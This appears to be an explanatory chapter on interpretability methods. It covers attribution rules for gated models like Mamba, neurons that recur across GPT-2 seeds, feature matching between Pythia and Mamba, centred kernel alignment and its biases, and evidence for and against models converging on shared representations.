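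Gates break the rule that gradient times input equals the output. For example, if both factors of a product are $x$ and $x$ is 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so gradient times input is 18, twice the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fix this by treating half of the product as a constant in the backward pass. They found that the rule also fails in the SiLU function, where they treat the sigmoid factor as a constant, and in the state update, where they treat the input-dependent matrices as constants. The fix for products also applies to other architectures with gates.

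Gradient times input badly violated conservation in both a Mamba language model classifying film reviews and Vim-S, an image classifier. The new rules largely restored it. Conservation alone doesn't make an attribution correct, since giving the whole score to the first token would also satisfy it.

For the film reviews, the method gives each word a score. For Vim-S, it traces the score of one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes back to parts of the picture, which produces a heat map. A lens on an image classifier would similarly have to rank classes instead of words. Paulo and colleagues note that the tuned lens was partly inspired by earlier work that used linear probes to extract predictions from the intermediate layers of image classifiers. But a list of classes is much less expressive than a vocabulary. If no class is called "striped", the lens can't return that word, and the analyst has to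 look at the images that most activate a direction. Principal component analysis needs only image inputs, and activation patching needs only those and a class score to measure.

### How many neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the most similar neuron in each of the others, using the correlation $\rho$ of their activations over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best match $\bar\rho$ among random mixtures of neurons and averaged over the other models $m$:

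$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

In a medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess above 0.5. The share was about 4% in GPT-2 small and 1% in Pythia-160M. Models with different architectures or training text would probably share even fewer neurons.

The neurons that recur across models are unusually easy to describe. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and, less strongly, to words beginning with it. The recurring neurons are usually off and occasionally fire strongly, whereas the activations of other neurons are closer to a bell curve.

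A concept can be present in another model even if no single neuron there correlates strongly with the original one. Suppose one neuron fires on a rare subject, and another network splits that subject equally among four neurons. Each of the four correlates with the first at only about 0.5, and fails the test once the baseline is subtracted. The car neurons in Cammarata's small and large image classifiers differed in this way.

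Some findings about neurons as a group carried over much better. In GPT-2, neurons that raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years, became more and more common after about the middle layer. In the last layers, neurons that lower such scores became more common instead. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five GPT-2 models and largely the same one in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

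They also found a neuron in the final layer with large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. It lengthens the final residual stream vector, so normalisation shrinks the vector's other components and the model's prediction becomes less confident. Multiplying the neuron's output by the unembedding matrix would suggest that it does nothing. GPT-2 small has a similar neuron.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly raised the loss. But Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so the fairest comparison is with ablating other neurons that have equally large weights.

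### Shared features, different circuits

Mamba has no direct equivalent of a transformer's MLP neurons, so Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-160M with those from a similarly sized Mamba model trained on the same text with the same tokeniser. For each Pythia feature, they computed its highest correlation with any Mamba feature over a million tokens.

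| What they compared | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Two sets of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

The third row shows that retraining the autoencoders on the same model gives an average of only 0.81, so most of the first row's shortfall from a perfect match comes from the autoencoders. Changing the architecture lowers the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. Comparing neurons in the same way found almost no similarity.

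The average may overstate how much the models have in common. Each Pythia feature could match any of 589,824 Mamba features, and the pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens. Heap and colleagues found such features in transformers with random weights too. Wang and colleagues did not compare against a random model, so their results don't show how many matches depend on training. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Some of these pairs shared a theme but fired most strongly on different examples.

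Wang and colleagues then looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. In the sequence "lamp green seven lamp", a transformer's previous-token head adds a record of "lamp" at the position of "green". Mamba combines the two words one position later, at "seven", using a short convolution that blends each token with the three before it. Layer 17 stores the combination in its state, and the model retrieves "green" from that state at the second "lamp". The algorithm is the same, but an analyst who followed the transformer circuit and patched that layer only at "green" would find almost no effect.

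### Centred kernel alignment

Matching features one by one requires a trained autoencoder for every layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole layers at once, even if they have different widths. The analyst runs both models on the same $n$ inputs, records an $n\times p_1$ table $X$ and an $n\times p_2$ table $Y$, and subtracts the mean from each column. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

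where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals

$$\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j),$$

so CKA measures whether inputs that are similar in one model are similar in the other. Rotating either table or multiplying it by a constant makes no difference. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed CKA for neural networks and found that it matched corresponding layers across random seeds and architectures where earlier methods failed.

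CKA gives far more weight to directions with high variance. Suppose four objects vary in colour and shape. Model $X$ represents only colour, as $(1,1,-1,-1)$. Model $Y$ represents colour identically and has a second coordinate for shape, $(1,-1,1,-1)$. Their CKA is 0.71. Multiplying $Y$'s shape coordinate by three lowers CKA to 0.11, while multiplying its colour coordinate by three instead raises CKA to 0.99. $Y$ contains the same information in all three cases. A few massive activations can therefore determine the result, just as they can determine the first principal component.

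The number of inputs matters as well. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random tables with no relationship to each other. When both have width $p$, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

With a width of 4,096, two unrelated tables would score about 0.85 for 700 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their baseline should be lower, but it isn't zero. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings and found that shuffling the recordings often barely changed the ordinary CKA score. A debiased version correctly gave about zero for shuffled and random data.

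Debiasing doesn't solve every problem with CKA. Murphy and colleagues cite work showing that moving a subset of the activations can change CKA almost at will without changing what the network does. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) says CKA remains popular and proposes a related distance with bounds on its estimation error.

### Are models converging?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two models, they find each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in both and measure how many neighbours the two sets share. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other.

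"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models by giving the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. It then checked whether pictures that the vision model represented similarly had captions that the language model also represented similarly. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions. Small networks trained on a single task may therefore differ more. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), the CKA scores of such networks clustered by architecture. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that image models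 and language models may never become identical, because a picture and its caption hold different information.

Some of the evidence for convergence comes from faulty measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score as more similar for two reasons unrelated to what they represent. Greater width raises the baseline of CKA and similar measures. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare (144 for two 12-layer models, 6,400 for two 80-layer models), and researchers often report only the best pair.

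To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, find the best pair of layers again, and repeat this many times. If $c$ is a high quantile of the resulting scores, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

Calibration with a threshold of 0.80 turns a raw score of 0.85 into 0.25. After calibration, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures. Models still agreed on nearest neighbours, but not on the distances to them. Huh and colleagues' main experiments used nearest neighbours, so their results hold up better than the broad claim they based on those results.

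*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the convergence isn't only local. For each model, it connects all the inputs by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts how many links two models share. After calibration, this overlap also grew with model capacity. But at least half of the links in any such tree join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure is partly local.

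Both groups find that models agree less on distances than on neighbours. You et al. reduce the credit for a shared link when its relative length differs between the models. In their moderate setting, a 1% difference already cuts the credit to 37%, so low scores there are unsurprising. The trend with capacity flattens as the requirement becomes stricter, which is more informative than the low scores.

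*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that alignment may partly reflect spurious correlation, and that supporting a stronger hypothesis would require examining how models use their representations in tasks. Calibration addresses only part of this objection. Shuffling breaks the link between the two models' inputs, so it rules out agreement by chance, but it doesn't test whether training produced the agreement. Two untrained language models could also agree about which sentences are neighbours, because sentences with the same words get similar vectors in both.

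Agreement between models about neighbours gives an analyst some reason to expect that months will also lie in order around a circle in a new model, but little reason to expect the circle to have the same size or share of the variance. The circle may therefore appear in different principal components. Similarly, *Convergent Evolution* found Fourier peaks in nearly every language model, but a probe could separate the remainders in only some of them.
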